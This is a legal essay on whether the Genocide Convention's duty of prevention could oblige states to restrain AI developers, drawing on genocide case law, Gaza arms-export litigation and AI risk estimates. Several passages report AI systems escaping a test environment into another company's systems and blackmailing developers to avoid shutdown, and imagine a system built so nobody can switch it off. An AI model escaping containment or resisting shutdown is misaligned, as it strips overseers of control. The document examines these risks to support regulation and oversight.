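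No court has said what probability of genocide makes a risk serious, but judges sometimes use probabilities for other purposes. In 1987 the US Supreme Court suggested that a one in ten chance of persecution could give an asylum seeker a "well-founded fear". In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court found that about 350 men whom Dutch troops had sent away from their base at Srebrenica would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving if they had stayed, and used that figure to work out how much the Netherlands owed their relatives. Both courts thought that a 10 per cent chance mattered, though neither was deciding when the duty to prevent genocide begins.

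There are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold for the risk of genocide. Nobody can calculate precisely how likely a massacre is, and Forlati pointed out that even unmistakable risk factors may lead to something less serious, or to nothing at all. A fixed threshold would also encourage governments to argue that a danger they had ignored fell just below it. But without one, a government cannot easily tell in advance whether it has to act.

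### What a government should have known

The duty also binds a state that "should normally have learned" of the risk. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which means the law treats people as knowing what they would have found out with reasonable care. Without such a rule, a government could escape the duty by not reading its reports. The word "normally" suggests comparing the government with a reasonably competent one that had the same access and resources. The comparison should not rely on hindsight.

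The Court had dealt with a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case. It held that the presence of mines in Albania's waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew of them. But a state's exclusive control of its territory makes it hard for outsiders to get direct proof, so the Court was willing to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that its lookout posts would have noticed anyone laying mines, so the Court concluded that Albania must have known.

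By the same reasoning, a host state does not necessarily know what happens inside every laboratory on its territory. A claimant would have to show evidence comparable to the lookout posts, such as a government institute that tests the company's models or a law that requires the company to report dangerous results. A government with neither could more plausibly say that it did not know of the risk.

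This gives governments a reason not to look closely at AI companies, because the more they know, the more they may be obliged to do. The "should have known" part of the test reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the Court has never said how much a state must do to find out about dangers that nobody has reported to it. Forlati favoured better early-warning systems because they would make it harder for governments to plead ignorance, whether honestly or not.

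### What has counted as a warning

An order from the Court is the clearest warning a state can get. Forlati considered Serbia's awareness beyond doubt because the Court had already announced the risk in its order of April 1993. The Court made a similar order against Myanmar in January 2020. The Jerusalem Post's *World Court orders Myanmar to impose measures to protect Rohingya* reported a finding that the Rohingya remained "at serious risk of genocide". UN investigators had warned of this in similar terms a few months earlier.

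Such an order may also put other states on notice. SOAS's *South Africa v Israel, provisional measures and the obligation to prevent genocide* argues that once the Court makes a preliminary finding of a well-supported risk of genocide, every other state must avoid doing anything that might assist genocide. Wilde (2024), in a legal opinion on Gaza, read the Court's orders of January and March 2024 as findings made "at the level of plausibility".

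It is less clear what the Court finds plausible when it makes these orders. Joan Donoghue, its president at the time of the January 2024 order, said afterwards that the Court had found it plausible that Palestinians had a right to protection from genocide, but had not found the claim of genocide itself plausible. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) also complains that nobody quite knows what the plausibility test involves. Such an order certainly gives governments reason to investigate, but whether it proves a serious risk depends on what the judges say about the facts.

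Governments can also learn of a risk from diplomats, as Belgrade did from Carl Bildt, or from their own troops. In 2011 a Dutch appeal court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men sent away from the base at Srebrenica. The court ruled this way partly because Dutch soldiers had already seen Bosnian Serb forces abusing and killing people outside.

States sometimes receive more specific intelligence. In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant who had orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected the purpose was to exterminate them, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. UN officials told Dallaire to brief the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. This was an unusually plain warning, though no international court has ruled on what those three states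 knew at the time.

Public threats and hate speech matter too, especially when they come from people with the power to act on them. In the Myanmar judgment, the Court examined anti-Rohingya speech by the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and by a network of military accounts on Facebook. The Court used this speech to infer intent, but anyone who had read it before August 2017 would also have had reason to worry.

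All these warnings were about particular people who threatened a particular group. The UN's 2014 checklist for spotting atrocities in advance has a similar focus. Its 14 risk factors include armed conflict, a record of past abuses and discrimination against a protected group. An AI laboratory in a peaceful democracy would show few of them. The two most likely to apply are signs of an intent to destroy a group and the capacity to commit atrocities.

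### Does a worse outcome need a lower probability?

People ordinarily judge a risk by its size as well as its likelihood. A one in a thousand chance of rain is not a serious risk, but few people would board a plane with a one in a thousand chance of crashing. The American judge Learned Hand turned this idea into a formula for negligence in 1947. A person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If L is a thousand times larger, P can be a thousand times smaller and still justify the same precaution.

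International law on environmental harm already considers severity as well as probability to some extent. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The International Court of Justice also considered the two factors together in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. If the same approach applied to genocide, a small chance that someone would use AI to destroy an entire people might count as a serious risk.

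Two objections apply to using the formula for the Genocide Convention. First, genocide is always terrible, so the judges presumably already had its gravity in mind when they required a "serious" risk. Second, the formula fails for extinction, because L is so large that almost any P is enough. A government would then have to act even on a threat from a teenager with a laptop, and the word "serious" would exclude almost nothing.

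A more modest version avoids both objections. A threat to a whole people could reasonably require action at a lower probability than a threat to one town, as long as the probability rests on evidence about actual people and what they can do. But only harm that would be genocide can justify this lower threshold, so a state does not have a greater duty under the Convention because an accident might kill eight billion people.

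The European Court of Human Rights uses a narrower test for threats to life, which Forlati cites as an example of how judges can make a duty of prevention more definite. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, and after months of increasingly alarming behaviour he shot the boy and killed his father. The police had received many warnings, but the court held that there was no decisive stage at which they should have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. But it rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard could count as a breach.

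The test in the 2007 judgment requires a serious risk of genocide, but not an immediate one. A requirement of immediacy would be a problem for a claim about AI, since a developer might be years away from having a dangerous system. A duty that began only once the danger was immediate would also come too late to be much use against people who need years to prepare. Judges might still want some sign that the danger was more than distant speculation.

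### What governments know about AI

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 gave no estimate or evidence and is now mainly of historical interest. Governments responded that November at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States, China, the United Kingdom, 25 other countries and the European Union declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They cannot easily claim today that they were unaware of this possibility.

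The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives governments a regular review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The report found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was.

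More evidence has emerged since then. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that evidence of the incident be preserved. The article observed that the case for limits on AI used to rest on extrapolation and now rests partly on incident reports.

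On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called on the countries that host or supply AI developers to agree on what AI must never be allowed to do. He also wanted independent checks to replace companies' self-reporting. His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail developers to avoid being switched off.

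Türk's speech is quite strong as notice because it came from a senior UN official, was public, and addressed host states in particular. However, it was not a finding that any particular company was dangerous, and the Council cannot bind states.

Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger gave this as a personal view and considered current models low-risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, dismisses the danger.

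Surveys give lower figures. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. That estimate therefore includes outcomes in which people survive.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. But the superforecasters have not predicted AI progress well. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so. This doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, but it is a reason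 not to rely too heavily on their low estimate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested theory, but there is no precedent or comparable theory for extinction by AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and writing them as percentages makes them look more scientific than they are.

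The duty to prevent genocide has never depended on a measured probability. In July 1995, nobody gave Belgrade a percentage for the risk at Srebrenica. Critics of the numerical estimates of AI risk are largely right, and a court should not treat 10 per cent as a measurement just because a well-informed person said it. But if many well-informed people consider a disaster possible, a sensible government looks into it, even when others think those people are badly mistaken.

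### Accident, purpose and genocide

A government could therefore have good reason to fear AI and still know of no serious risk of genocide. Three dangers need separate evidence:

- AI kills everyone although nobody wanted it to.
- Someone uses AI to kill everyone on purpose.
- Someone uses AI to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such.

Most of the published evidence concerns accidents. Both of Türk's examples involve systems that act against their makers' wishes, and Hubinger's job is to stop AI from doing that. The surveys had no question about whether anyone would intend the outcome.

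There is some evidence about the risk of deliberate killing. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo would have wanted such help. It tried to spread anthrax before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. But Aum did not choose those victims for their nationality or religion, so a similar attack with better weapons might be mass murder on a huge scale without being genocide.

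An invented example shows how far apart the probabilities can be. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction by accident. The official also thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the head of a certain laboratory wants to destroy a particular people. If so, there is a 5 per cent chance that the laboratory will have a system capable of it, and then a 50 per cent chance that its head will go ahead. The chance of genocide is

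0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The official has every reason to worry about the laboratory, but the 10 per cent figure plays no part in the calculation.

### What a developer's statement adds

Suppose the head of the laboratory announces, in earnest, that this people should be destroyed. The official might raise the first figure from 2 per cent to 80. The chance of genocide then rises to 2 per cent, forty times what it was, although the technology has not changed. An open statement can matter this much because intent is usually the hardest thing to find out. It also weakens any claim of ignorance, since a government would struggle to explain how it missed a public statement by a well-known executive.

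Someone who predicts that AI will replace humans, or who would accept human extinction on a condition, as Richard Sutton would, has not announced a plan or singled out a protected group, so their statements are weak evidence of a serious risk of genocide. A regulator might still be justified in asking a few questions if the speaker heads a frontier AI company.

Even an explicit threat adds little to the risk if the laboratory lacks the capability to carry it out. If it could not build or obtain a system able to destroy a people, the second figure in the calculation is zero, and so is the result. Min Aung Hlaing's words were dangerous largely because he commanded an army. A professor with the same views but no access to powerful systems might be guilty of incitement if he called on others to kill, but he would not by himself create a serious risk that AI would destroy a people.

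Capability can change quickly, though. The professor might take over a well-funded company, or a model strong enough to help him might become free to download. A government that reasonably dismissed his threat in the spring could know of a serious risk by the autumn, even if he said nothing new.

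## Has the duty ever been used to make a state restrain its own companies?

Claimants have invoked the duty to try to make governments act over the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. They argue that Israel is committing genocide, or may be, and that other states must stop their own companies from supplying its army. Israel strongly denies the accusation, and the International Court of Justice has not yet given a final judgment in South Africa's case against it.

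In none of the leading cases has a court ordered a state to restrain a company in order to prevent genocide. A Dutch appeal court came closest. It found a serious risk and held that the Netherlands had to respond, but refused to order any of the measures the claimants wanted. (The Court's finding against Myanmar involved private people at home, but they were villagers who joined in the attacks, not a business.)

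| Case | Latest known step | Legal basis of the ruling | Ruling on the duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. Germany | Hearings on jurisdiction, September 2026 | So far only an interim order, from April 2024 | None yet |
| Dutch case on F-35 parts | Supreme Court, October 2025, then a new decision by the minister | Arms-export law | None |
| Dutch case on exports and settlement trade | Hague Court of Appeal, November 2025 | The duty to prevent, applied through Dutch tort law | The duty applies, but the judges ordered nothing |
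| Al-Haq's case in Britain | Court of Appeal, November 2025 | Constitutional and administrative law | The judges declined to decide |

### Nicaragua's case against Germany

Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice on 1 March 2024, claiming that Germany had failed to prevent genocide and had contributed to it (Talmon, *Nicaragua v. Germany*, 2025). Germany supplied 31 per cent of Israel's imports of major arms between 2021 and 2025, second only to the United States, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Law for Palestine. Nicaragua claimed that Germany had authorised about €326 million of military exports in 2023, some €300 million of it after the war began, according to JURIST's *ICJ declines to halt German military aid to Israel* (2024).

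The Court refused Nicaragua's request for provisional measures on 30 April 2024. It relied on Germany's account of its system for licensing arms exports, and on a significant fall in the value of the licences granted since November 2023. The Court did not find that Germany had complied with the law, and it declined to drop the case. Still, the order suggests that a government with a working licensing system and falling exports is in a much better position than Serbia was in 2007, when it could not show that it had done anything to prevent genocide.

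Since then the two sides have argued about jurisdiction. Germany's legal adviser, Julia Monar, told the judges in September 2026 that the Court can act only if there is a "dispute", as JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026) reported. Germany says no sufficiently established dispute existed when Nicaragua sued. It also relies on the *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a 1954 case, which bars the Court from judging an absent state, in this case Israel. Nicaragua replies that the case concerns Germany's own conduct, and it accused Germany at the hearings of "facilitating" genocide, according to Naharnet's *Nicaragua tells top UN court Germany is violating international law* (2026).

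In *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*, Van den Berg (2026) expected a ruling on jurisdiction by the end of 2026, and Law for Palestine expected one before February 2027. If Nicaragua wins that stage, a final judgment will still take years.

Nicaragua's complaint also covers Germany's obligations concerning corporations under its jurisdiction. Law for Palestine connects this part of the case with companies that exploit or pillage Palestinian resources. So although it sounds close to the question of AI developers, a ruling on it might rest on the law of occupation and not address the duty to prevent genocide.

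### Two Dutch cases

The F-35 is a fighter jet that the United States and several partner countries build together. Firms send parts for it from the Netherlands to various countries under a permanent export licence that a Dutch minister granted in 2016. After the war in Gaza began, the minister reviewed the licence and let exports to Israel continue. Oxfam Novib and other organisations sued, and in February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the state to stop the exports within seven days. The minister changed the licence to comply, and the state appealed.

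On 3 October, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) held that the appeal judges should not have decided for themselves whether there was a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of the laws of war. They could only tell the minister to consider that question. The Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to decide again. It took the "clear risk" test from a Dutch decree, the Arms Trade Treaty and a common position of the European Union, not from the Genocide Convention.

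The minister did not have to review the licence when circumstances changed, according to the abstract of *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, an article from the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. The strict test applied only because the minister had chosen to review the licence. This gives governments an incentive not to review licences. Critics in Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) thought the judges had focused too much on the wording of the rules and too little on their purpose.

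PAX's *Crucial victory*, an announcement by one of the claimants, reports that the government kept the ban after the new review. This is the most concrete result in any of these cases, because exporters lost permission to supply Israel. The claimants obtained it through ordinary arms-export law.

The second Dutch case did rely on the duty to prevent genocide. Ten Palestinian and Dutch organisations announced it in October 2024, according to SOMO's *Dutch State accused of failing to prevent genocide*. They wanted the court to ban exports of military and dual-use goods to Israel, and of dogs that its army might use. They also wanted the state to stop Dutch companies such as Booking.com from doing business with Israeli settlements.

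In its judgment of 6 November 2025, the Hague Court of Appeal held that "it must be assumed" that there was a serious risk of genocide in Gaza. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dutch Court of Appeal Recognizes a Serious Risk of Genocide in Gaza* (2025), by the lawyer Otto Spijkers, explains the court's reasoning. The judges inferred the risk from the International Court of Justice's orders against Israel and from reports by human rights organisations. The Netherlands had repeatedly argued that only an international court could decide whether the duty applied. The judges rejected this because the duty would be of little practical use if states could wait for an international court's final judgment before acting.

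Their reading of the orders is open to question, because the president of the International Court of Justice at the time later denied that the court had found the claim of genocide plausible. But the conclusion did not depend on the orders alone, and some Dutch officials had already reached a similar one. In a note sent to parliament in July 2025, they accepted that the Netherlands had a duty to try to prevent genocide and could be liable if it did not. TRT World's *Dutch court sees 'risk' of Israel's Gaza genocide* (2025) reported that the government nevertheless denied violating the Convention.

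The appeal court rejected each of the claimants' demands for a different reason. The Netherlands was already refusing licences for military goods that Israel might use in Gaza. A ban on exporting dogs would have required new legislation, which judges cannot order. The state had a policy of discouraging companies from trading in the settlements, and nobody had shown that it did not work. The judges did accept that the state must take steps against trade and investment that help to maintain the illegal situation in the occupied territories. They based that duty on a July 2024 advisory opinion on the occupation, and left the choice of steps to the government.

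Lydia de Leeuw of SOMO, a Dutch research organisation and one of the claimants, called the ruling "an important precedent" in SOMO's *Dutch court*. It is one, but only for the limited point that a national court can find a serious risk without waiting for the International Court of Justice, and can ask whether its own government has done enough.

### Al-Haq's challenge to British licences

In September 2024 the British government suspended licences for military goods that Israel might use in Gaza, because ministers had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war. They exempted F-35 parts unless a part was identifiably going to Israel. British firms make parts such as ejection seats and tail sections, and many of the parts go into a pool of spares that all users of the aircraft share. The defence secretary advised that cutting off Israel would disrupt the whole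 programme and so weaken NATO.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, arguing among other things that Britain was breaching its duty to prevent genocide. Al-Haq lost, but the High Court's judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) shows how officials decided whether there was a serious risk.

In June 2024 the officials accepted that conduct in Gaza could "in principle" amount to the physical element of genocide, so their assessment depended on intent. They asked whether Israel's conduct and statements came close to making genocidal intent the only reasonable inference, and decided that a legitimate military campaign was a plausible alternative explanation. This looks like the wrong test, because it is meant for proving genocide, and a government that uses it to assess risk will find none until it is nearly certain of the crime.

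The government's lawyers had a second line of defence, which was the 2007 rule that a state can breach the duty only if genocide actually occurs. They said that Al-Haq would have to prove genocide in Gaza, and also that withdrawing from the F-35 supply chain was a means reasonably available to Britain. (One of these lawyers, Sam Wordsworth, had argued Germany's case against Nicaragua the year before.)

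The High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim on 30 June 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November. Al-Haq responded that the British government still had a clear obligation to prevent genocide, even if judges would not enforce it, and asked members of parliament to demand the latest official assessment of Israel's conduct. Al-Haq is right on the first point, because the judges held only that it was not for them to decide whether Britain had complied with the duty.

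### Why national judges hold back

In Britain, a treaty becomes part of domestic law only if Parliament passes an act incorporating it. This rule prevents ministers from changing the law simply by signing treaties. Parliament has made genocide a crime, but it has never enacted the state's duty to prevent it. A judge may still interpret an unincorporated treaty if a question of domestic law depends on it, which British lawyers call a "domestic foothold". In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), Al-Haq argued that it had such a foothold because the official criteria for arms exports promise respect for Britain's international obligations. The Court of Appeal found that the minister had stepped outside those criteria when making the F-35 exception, and this was enough to defeat the appeal.

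British judges also leave national security and foreign policy largely to ministers, who answer to Parliament. The appeal judges accepted that it could be rational to think the need to keep supplying F-35 parts would outweigh any risk, however great, that Israel would break the law. The High Court was reluctant to condemn, in effect, the conduct of a foreign state at war. If it had to say anything about the treaties, it would ask only whether the government's view of them was "tenable", and it thought the view was.

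In the Netherlands, by contrast, treaties can bind directly, but a person can rely on a treaty provision in court only if it is unconditional and precise enough for judges to apply. Dutch courts have consistently held that Article I is not, because it leaves states so much choice about how to prevent genocide. Spijkers objected that judges apply many provisions that are just as vague. The Hague appeal judges avoided this problem by asking whether the state had broken the general standard of care in Dutch tort law, and they used the Convention to help define that standard.

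The breadth of the duty therefore makes it harder to enforce. A state must use all reasonable means, so it can nearly always say that it has chosen different ones from the one the claimant prefers. A claimant would have the best chance against a government that had done nothing, or where only one measure could work. Dutch judges have been bolder in other areas, as when they ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions in the *Urgenda* case. But there they could set a figure and let the government decide how to reach it, and nobody has proposed a comparable figure for preventing genocide.

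### What United Nations investigators said about companies

Two United Nations reports in 2025 went further than the courts. In September, a commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejected. The commission called on every state to make sure that companies on its territory were not involved in genocide or helping anyone commit it. A claimant would want to apply almost exactly this duty to AI developers, but the commission can only make recommendations.

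Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, had examined the companies in a report to the Human Rights Council that summer, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose findings are not binding. Albanese named dozens of companies, including arms makers, banks and travel sites, and wrote that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, gave Israel's government very wide access to their cloud and AI services. The report also covered IBM and Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Albanese called on states to impose an arms embargo and hold companies to account, and on prosecutors to investigate executives.

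The companies deny wrongdoing. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its cloud or AI products had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Google has said that its main contract with Israel's government is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Palantir has denied any connection with Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems for selecting targets, while defending its other work for Israel. Israel's mission in Geneva called the report legally groundless and defamatory. The United States, where all five technology companies are based, imposed sanctions on Albanese in July 2025, partly over letters she had sent to American firms.

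In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service, without a government order. The episode shows that a technology company can sometimes withdraw a dangerous capability much faster than a court can rule on it, at least if the customer depends on the company's servers.

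### What the Myanmar judgment adds

Lawyers began applying the judgment of 19 November 2026 to Gaza within a day. Experts quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026) thought it would help South Africa's case against Israel, because it established that genocidal intent can exist alongside a military objective. In *After Myanmar*, Mann (2026) agreed that the legal case was now considerably stronger, but warned that politics might make the Court more cautious when it decided the case against Israel.

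These comments concern Israel, not the states and firms that supply it. In September, the Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) had recommended that Myanmar's neighbours in South-East Asia reassess their economic relations with the country. It also offered other states advice on trade and sanctions for after the judgment.

The judgment weakens both arguments Britain used against Al-Haq. If Pavlopoulos is right that a serious risk can be enough for a breach, a government can no longer defend itself by saying that nobody has proved a genocide. Officials also can no longer rule out genocidal intent merely because a campaign had a real military purpose. Neither point would have helped Al-Haq overcome the rule about treaties that Parliament has not enacted, but they could matter more in the German case. The hearings there ended ten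 weeks before the Myanmar judgment, so Nicaragua could not rely on the judgment then, but it surely would if the case went ahead.

### From arms exporters to AI developers

The firms that make F-35 parts are mostly private, but their governments' main defences did not rely on that. A host state probably could not defend itself by arguing that an AI developer is a private company. Governments can also act without a court order. Daily Sabah (2025) reports that Slovenia banned all arms trade with Israel in August 2025 and that Spain says it stopped sales in October 2023.

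They can do this easily because nobody may export weapons without a licence, so a minister need only withhold a signature. Few governments have to approve the training of a powerful AI model in the same way. Without such a power, a claimant in a national court might meet the same answer as the Dutch organisations did over the dogs, that only parliament can create one. (An international court would be less impressed, since a state cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by pointing to gaps in its own law.)

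The arms cases set a fairly demanding example of how a state should inform itself. British officials kept a database of evidence about Gaza and reviewed it regularly, although Israel would share only some of the information they wanted. The CAVV, which advises the Dutch government on international law, thinks a state should look for information itself. According to a Dutch senate document, the committee would count UN reports, diplomatic notes, news stories and even social media videos as possible sources of a state's knowledge. A host state could learn far more about an AI laboratory within its borders, because it can pass laws that compel the laboratory to answer questions.

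Dutch government lawyers argued that a ban on F-35 parts would be pointless because the United States would deliver them anyway. The High Court in London similarly said that suspending British exports would not remove the grave danger to life in Gaza. The International Court of Justice rejected this defence in 2007, but national judges evidently still accept it, so the host state of an AI developer might well try it. The state would probably also appeal to national security again, since a government that regards its leading AI company as vital to defence could say that closing it was not a reasonable measure.

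The comparison fails on the evidence. In 2024, British officials saw no serious risk of genocide in Gaza, even though the people at risk were an identified group, a war was under way and tens of thousands had died. A claimant who warned about an AI developer might have no victims to point to and no agreed victim group.

In another respect the claim against a developer would be simpler. An exporter of aircraft parts is several steps away from any killing, and a judge must decide what a foreign army is doing before deciding what the exporter's government should have done. A developer who planned to destroy a people would be the main perpetrator. British judges would not have to condemn a foreign government, and stopping the company might end the danger. Companies that sold it chips or rented it computing power would be in the exporters' position.

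## What would a host state have to do about such a developer?

If killing all humans counts as genocide, and a government learns of a serious risk that someone in its AI industry will attempt it, the government must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent the attempt. Unlike Serbia in 1995, it can send inspectors to the developer's premises, and police if the developer refuses them entry.

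Most advice on preventing genocide assumes that the danger is abroad. Global Challenges, a publication of the Geneva Graduate Institute, gives as examples economic sanctions, diplomatic pressure, suspending arms sales, humanitarian aid, cooperating with the courts and speaking out at the United Nations. Apart from cooperating with the courts, none of these is much use against a company in one's own capital. A host state would rely on ordinary regulation and policing, and the Court has never described what that should look like. (The ruling against Myanmar does not help much here, because the obvious first step in that case was for the government to call off its own soldiers.)

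### From asking questions to closing the laboratory

The mildest measure is an inquiry, in which officials read what the founder has written, interview staff and ask for the company's test results. An inquiry requires few resources, and a government needs one to choose sensibly among stronger measures. A state that received a credible warning and made no inquiry would struggle to show due diligence under almost any interpretation of that standard.

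A reporting duty requires a company to give the government information without being asked. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Critics thought this stretched the statute, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the United States would still find it harder to argue that no such measure was available, because it had already used one.

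Licensing is stricter, because a company may not train or release a powerful model until the government approves. The company has to show that its work is safe, so officials don't need to prove that it is dangerous. However, a licensing system takes a long time to set up and burdens every developer in order to restrain a few.

Governments can also restrict computing power. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. Officials with the right powers could order a cloud company to drop one customer, or a grid operator to cut off one building. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, is much broader. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The duty to prevent genocide would not require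 such a broad measure to deal with one laboratory. The moratorium might not even stop the laboratory, which could carry on in the data centres it already had.

American law on biological weapons is a useful model for stronger powers. The government can ask a civil court to forbid someone from preparing such a weapon or threatening to, and it can seize the material. In an emergency, it can seize the material first and go to a judge afterwards. No comparable American statute covers AI models. Police could still get an ordinary warrant for computers that somebody intends to use in a crime, but they would need evidence of a particular crime, not just of a dangerous project.

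Prosecution usually takes longest, since it requires an offence and a trial. But an arrest can stop a plan the same day if the plan depends on a few people.

Which of these measures the duty would require depends on the person the warning is about. The next three examples involve people with similar opinions but very different means and plans.

### A commentator who builds nothing

A writer with a large following but no laboratory or plan argues that humans should make way for AI and that nobody should mourn them.

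The duty requires almost nothing of the state in this case, because the writer is not preparing anything, and approving of an outcome is different from intending to bring it about. Officials might reasonably check that the writer does not finance or advise anyone more dangerous, but after that they should leave the writer alone.

Writing that human extinction would be fine is probably not direct and public incitement to genocide, because it doesn't ask anyone to do anything. Courts have kept that offence narrow. In a 2007 case about a radio station and a newspaper that had whipped up hatred of the Tutsi, the appeal judges of the Rwanda tribunal held that hate speech is incitement only if it amounts to a call to commit genocide, although a speaker can make that call in coded words that the audience understands. The speaker must also have specific intent.

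The Myanmar judgment suggests that the offence remains hard to prove. The Court spent eighteen paragraphs (489 to 506) on incitement and was "not fully persuaded" by The Gambia's claims, as Amos put it. Yet the military's hate speech did help to prove genocidal intent. An essay about the moral worth of digital minds is nowhere near that kind of speech. (It would be rash to read too much into this part of the ruling. The claims concerned private people, and Marko Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, named incitement as one of the issues that still needed careful analysis.)

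In all three examples, a government may treat someone's words as evidence that justifies looking into what that person is doing, even when it could never punish the words as an offence.

Human rights law puts firm limits on going further. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows no exceptions to the right to hold an opinion. States may restrict the expression of opinions, but only by law, for certain purposes such as public safety or the rights of others, and as far as necessary. The duty to prevent genocide does not override this, because the Court held that a state must act within the limits of international law. Banning the writer's books or jailing the writer would therefore be unlawful in any country bound by the Covenant. The United States and the United Kingdom are bound by it, while China signed in 1998 but has never ratified it.

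The United States protects speech more strongly than the Covenant does. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. When Congress made genocide a federal crime in 1988, it similarly defined incitement as urging others to act imminently, in circumstances where they are substantially likely to do so. The maximum sentence for incitement is five years.

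Unlike American law, the Convention does not require that the violence be imminent. If a writer publishes a call for followers to take jobs at AI companies and, when the machines are strong enough, help the machines kill a country's whole population, that may well be incitement under the Convention immediately. An American prosecutor would probably lose the case because nobody is going to act for years.

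The United States anticipated this kind of conflict when it joined the Convention, on the condition that nothing in the treaty requires or authorises action that the US Constitution, as the United States interprets it, prohibits. Several European governments objected, some because a state cannot normally use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. Whatever its legal effect, the condition does not prevent the FBI from investigating followers who apply for the jobs.

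### A founder who welcomes successors and follows the rules

In another hypothetical case, the founder of a frontier laboratory holds the same opinions and says in interviews that AI will be a worthy heir to humanity. The company publishes its safety tests, reports incidents and does what regulators ask, and no one has found any sign of a plan to hurt people.

Strictly speaking, this should not trigger the duty either, because nobody has grounds to suspect the founder of specific intent. But the founder, unlike the writer, may soon have the means to do enormous harm, so a careful government would go further and ask what the founder expects to happen to the people whom AI succeeds, and who else in the company must agree before it releases a model or lets one act more freely.

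Ordinary safety rules mostly aim to stop criminals from misusing a model and to stop a model from doing things its makers did not want. They may overlook a danger specific to a founder who thinks that AI deserves its independence. Such a founder might comply with every rule of this kind and still deliberately build a system that nobody can switch off. Regulators should therefore ask the company directly whether it can shut down its own systems, and should test the answer. They can ask every laboratory the same question, so that nobody is singled out for an opinion.

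The best evidence of a hidden plan would probably come from employees. California already protects some AI workers from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks. Giving staff a safe way to report what they have heard in meetings would be quite valuable and would cost a government very little.

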